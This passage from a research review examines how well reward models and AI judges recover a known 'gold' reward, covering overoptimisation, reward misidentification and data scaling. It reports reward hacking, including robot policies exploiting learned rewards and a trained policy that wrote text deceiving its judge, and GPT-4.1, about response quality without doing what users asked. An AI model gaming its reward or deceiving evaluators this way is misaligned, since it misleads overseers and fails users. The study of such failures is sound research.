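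The studies agree most clearly that a smaller set of well-chosen pairs can do nearly as well as a much larger one, and sometimes better. This holds for both human and synthetic labels, though the reasoning results on Skywork suggest that some skills need the larger set. Random labelling errors are tolerable in both kinds of data if most labels are correct and there are more pairs than needed.

Researchers also broadly agree that a pair needs a real difference in the intended quality, and that a clear label helps most when the model hasn't already learned it. Three more specific findings are supported only by synthetic labels: a larger quality difference stops helping beyond a certain point, the chosen response can be mediocre, and explicit and implicit margins work best together. These findings come from training policies, so they are still hypotheses about reward models. Lin and colleagues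 tested their case for large margins only on human labels, and an AI judge's confident mistakes could easily pass their filter.

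## How much of a known reward is recovered, and does it hold when a policy is trained on it?

When experimenters label pairs with a known reward, they can measure how much of it a reward model recovers. They can also train a policy on the reward model and check whether the policy also improves under the known reward.

### The gold-reward design

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets out the version of this experiment that later studies of language models have followed. A large reward model with fixed weights, the gold reward model, scores two responses to the same prompt, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen response. A smaller proxy reward model trains on these labels but not on the scores. The experimenters then optimise a policy against the proxy and use the gold model to score the policy's responses along the way. The gold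 model's scores replace human judgements, which would be too expensive to collect at every stage.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs, and held back a tenth of them for testing. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Two even smaller proxies did little better than chance, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

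The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the policy's weights. In both cases, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy measures how far optimisation has moved the responses away from what the policy would have written before. For best-of-$n$ sampling it follows directly from the number of responses:

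$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

### The gold score rises and then falls

As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. This is overoptimisation, where the policy keeps getting better at what the proxy measures but gets worse at what the proxy was supposed to learn.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

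$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes how quickly it wears off. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.3. The table shows what happens as the proxy chooses among more responses.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
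| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.16 |

With these coefficients, choosing from 60,000 responses is worse than choosing from four. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. If $\beta$ fell to 0.2 in this example, the peak would move from 43 responses to about 1,400, and the gain there would rise from 0.83 to 1.25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on 60,000 and found that it predicted the results well.

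In these experiments, penalising the policy for its KL divergence from the starting point worked like stopping early. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Using a larger policy didn't avoid the problem either. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

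### Why more optimisation can make a policy worse

The simplest explanation is that the proxy's score is the gold score plus random error. A search for the highest proxy score then partly selects for lucky errors. If the gold scores and the errors are independent, follow bell curves and have averages of zero, a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

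When the two variances are equal, responses with a proxy score of 4 have an average true reward of 2, and those with a proxy score of 6 have an average of 3. The proxy score is twice the average true reward, but a higher score still means a better response on average. This kind of error can explain why the true reward rises less than the proxy score, but not why it falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the training pairs. Suppose the longer answer is better in every training pair because the shorter one leaves out something useful. A proxy that learns to reward length will rank those pairs correctly. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, until they are much longer than the question needs. The proxy's score keeps rising because no training pair contained a longer answer that was worse. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long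 answers in other experiments with the same setup, but they inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves and didn't test it directly.

The mechanism is easier to see in simulated robots, where the true reward is a known formula. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic pairs for each of three tasks. Each pair compared two recorded attempts, and the true reward determined which was better. The paper then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

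| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning algorithm didn't cause the failures, because in all three tasks the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. In the feeding task, the failing policy scored 277 points and the other scored 124.

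The spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded feeding attempts. Suppose we measure its position in centimetres from the mouth, with positive numbers in front and negative numbers behind. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in either direction, but the learned reward fell as the signed position increased, so it was higher behind the mouth than at it.

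| Spoon position | Minus the distance | Minus the signed position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two rules agree everywhere in front of the mouth, so held-out pairs from the same recordings can't be used to distinguish them. A policy that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head. In Pukdee and colleagues' terms, connectivity is close to zero for any test that includes such positions.

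In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Among the recorded attempts, the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also rewarded high speed, and none of those attempts had spun that fast. When Tien and colleagues removed inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speed, the policy improved dramatically. Higher held-out accuracy didn't reliably lead to better policies, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still failed.

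One remedy is to label new pairs as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the six-page answers and learns that they are bad. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and they didn't test it.

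### How many pairs a proxy needs

Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger proxies generally improved faster beyond that point, but they needed nearly as many comparisons to reach it. To check whether the proxies just needed more training steps, Gao and colleagues went through the same pairs four times instead of once. This didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many pairs raised it substantially. More pairs also delayed overoptimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

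Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The derivation assumes that the gold scores of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about any others, so it can't lead to a better choice than the best response it includes. The KL budget limits the gain in the same way, because choosing the best of $n$ responses uses about $\log n$ of it.

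A KL budget that is too small leaves some of the information in the preference pairs unused, while one that is too large may lead the policy to overoptimise. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, which in best-of-$n$ sampling means choosing from roughly ten times as many responses.

The derivation leaves out generalisation from seen responses to similar ones, which is the main thing a reward model does. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula with real models. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, 300 for each prompt. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gain in gold score.

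With the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a fit in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one in $M$. Returns therefore diminish quickly. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises the peak slightly more than going from 6,000 to 60,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new labels.

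The experiment is less decisive about the exact formula. A line in $\log M$, without the square root, explained 99.0% for the same proxy, though the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. In another set of runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The trend persisted, with fits between 94.7% and 96.3%, but the line in $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

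The smooth fit gives no sign of a threshold at 2,000 comparisons. The newer proxies may have needed fewer pairs because they started from better language models. The number of training steps and prompts also increased with the amount of data. Each step used 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the smallest dataset allowed one step and covered two prompts, while the largest allowed 500 steps and covered 1,000 prompts.

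The measured gains assume that a developer knows the best number of responses to sample. Aouad and colleagues found that number using the gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy doesn't have. They also didn't train a policy. They tested only best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of existing responses that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning.

### Judges that write their verdicts

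Some developers now replace the reward model with a language model that acts as a judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on short stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It labelled about 21,800 story pairs for smaller judges to learn from. The policy then wrote two stories for each new prompt, a small judge picked one, and the policy trained on that pair with DPO.

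In one run, both the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues rated each version of the policy on an Elo scale, as in chess, once using the small judge's verdicts and once using the gold judge's.

| Training step | Rating by the small judge | Rating by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1808 | 803 |
| 460 | 1972 | 502 |

The two scales are separate, so ratings can be compared only within a column. By the Elo formula, the small judge would choose the later version's story over the earlier version's 72% of the time, while the gold judge would choose the earlier version's 85% of the time. The exact size of the fall in the gold rating is uncertain, because that rating moved by 76 points between the last two measurements alone.

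This judge reasoned in writing before each verdict. Raychev and colleagues compared such judges with ones that gave only the answer. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons, and their average advantage over all eight was 126 points. Training a judge for longer could also make it more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

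*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* doesn't show that reasoning itself was harmful. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold labels, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so the two groups also differed in training method. The gold judge also gave only answers, and may have shared biases with the small answer-only judges.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found what looks like the opposite. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It gave responses to general requests a score from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to predict those scores. The table compares several of the smaller judges and shows their agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

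| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, first copied the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, first copied the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

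Agreement on held-out responses doesn't predict the results in the last column. The judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimised policies, while the one with the lowest led to policies that the gold judge rated highly. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed overoptimisation and raised the peak gold score, as larger proxies did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but none prevented it.

The successful judges were all trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. This may explain why the two studies' results differ, because Raychev and colleagues' gold judge had no written reasoning to copy. A judge trained only on labels or scores can learn to match them in some other way, which may fail on new kinds of responses. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

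However, the high gold scores did not mean that the policies had become good. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of the most successful policies and found that it consistently wrote text that deceived the gold judge about the quality of the response, without doing what the user had asked. Rewriting the judge's instructions to guard against this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a public benchmark. On that benchmark, the policy, which had only 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline chatbot in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models.

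Gao and colleagues anticipated a policy that manipulates its reward model, but thought their models were too weak to do it. In their experiments, the gold score fell when the responses got worse. Here it kept rising, so a researcher looking only at the scores would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Raychev and colleagues found, as had earlier work they cite, that accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor guide to results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, one of the papers they cite, compared nine reward models by the Arena scores of the chatbots trained on their choices. Raychev and colleagues also explain how two judges with the same error rate can have different effects. Suppose both rank 90% of pairs correctly, but one makes its mistakes on near-ties and the other whenever an answer is longer than 500 words.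 A policy can't gain much from the first judge's mistakes, but it can exploit the second judge's by writing long answers, and then that judge is wrong about most of what the policy writes.

Conversely, labels that often disagree can lead to similar policies. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human and synthetic labels for a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. The synthetic labels came from a known reward, and each human label was the majority verdict of fifty people. The policies received labels for 100 pairs in each of ten rounds during training.

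In the table, a policy scores 1 if it collected as much of the known reward as a policy trained directly on that reward. The first number in each cell is for human labels and the second is for synthetic ones.

| Task | Matching labels in round one | Score shortly after round one | Average up to the last round | Average after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
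| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

In the first round, people labelled the same pairs as a synthetic labeller that used the known reward. The two sets of labels matched least often for running, yet the policies trained on them performed most similarly on that task. Some of the mismatch was harmless, because people could call a pair a tie and the synthetic labeller never did. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties may explain why human labels worked better at the start, when most of the robot's movements were close to random and neither clip was a good example of the task.

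Choosing pairs on which people agreed didn't help much either. After one round, the 100 pairs with the most agreement led to worse standing and walking than 100 random pairs and about equally good running. The 100 pairs with the least agreement were the worst for all three tasks.

Policies trained on human and synthetic labels performed similarly until the last round of labels, after which those trained on synthetic labels performed better. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. But the researchers scored the policies with the same known reward that had produced the synthetic labels, which favoured those labels. People may have had a different idea of good walking, and their final labels may have brought the policy closer to it. The researchers also found that the policy people had taught to walk was running,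 since both of its feet left the ground at once.

The same pairs can also be good for training a policy and bad for training a reward model. Geng and colleagues improved a policy by always preferring a larger Qwen model's responses to a smaller one's, but didn't train a separate reward model on such pairs. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did so in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses to the same prompts from 30 language models and selected one pair per prompt under each of several rules. They used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

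| How they selected the pairs | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 32B Qwen model over 0.6B Qwen model, no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Two random responses, ranked by a judge | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best and worst responses, ranked by a judge | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality, ranked by a judge | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The Qwen pairs produced the best policy and the worst reward model of all the methods in the study. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair compares the same two models. We would also expect a poor reward model from such pairs based on the log-ratio formula from the two-generator analysis.

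More than half of the policy's average gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and the Qwen pairs did much worse with two similar training methods than with DPO. The table shows that a developer can't judge a set of pairs for training a reward model by how well it trained a policy, or vice versa. It doesn't show that a bad reward model can train a good policy, because DPO learns from the pairs directly and none of these policies was trained on the reward model in the same row.

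The method in the last row used a reward model to estimate the quality of all 30 responses and its uncertainty about each, then picked the two whose quality could plausibly differ most. A judge had to score only those two, rather than all 30 as in the row above. The resulting pairs worked well for both purposes.

### When the gold model is wrong

A gold reward model's scores are the truth only because the experiment defines them that way. Gao and colleagues' gold model was trained on human labels like any other reward model, so it had its own errors and shortcuts. They point out that real training has a second source of overoptimisation, the difference between what labellers mark as better and what people actually want, and that their design can't capture it. A proxy that matched the gold scores perfectly would also reward confident wrong answers if the gold model did.

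Recovery may also be easier in these experiments than it would be with human preferences. Gao and colleagues built the gold model, the proxies and the policies from the same family of language models, and they warn that correlations between reward models might keep their results from applying in real settings. The short-story experiment also used models from a single family. Models from the same family may easily learn the same features, including ones that people don't care about.

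The short-story experiment shows how loosely a proxy can track human preferences. The gold judge agreed with 79% of the Reddit votes on held-out pairs, and the best version of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with 83% of the gold judge's labels on the same stories. The small judge would agree with about 69% of the votes if the two judges' errors were independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 62% to 96% depending on how the errors overlap. The votes are also only indirect evidence of quality, because nobody asked the voters to compare the two stories.

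Those figures also apply only to stories written by people. Nobody measured how well the gold judge predicts human preferences for stories by a policy trained against another judge, and it may give high ratings to stories that readers would not. In one of the runs it rated well, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had another, larger Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories by 4-billion-parameter policies, half of them trained with 4-billion-parameter judges and half with 14-billion-parameter ones. Each pair had one story from an answer-only run and one from the matching reasoning run. Each story came from the point in its run when the gold judge rated the policy highest. The larger model preferred the answer-only story in 42 pairs, about what chance would give.
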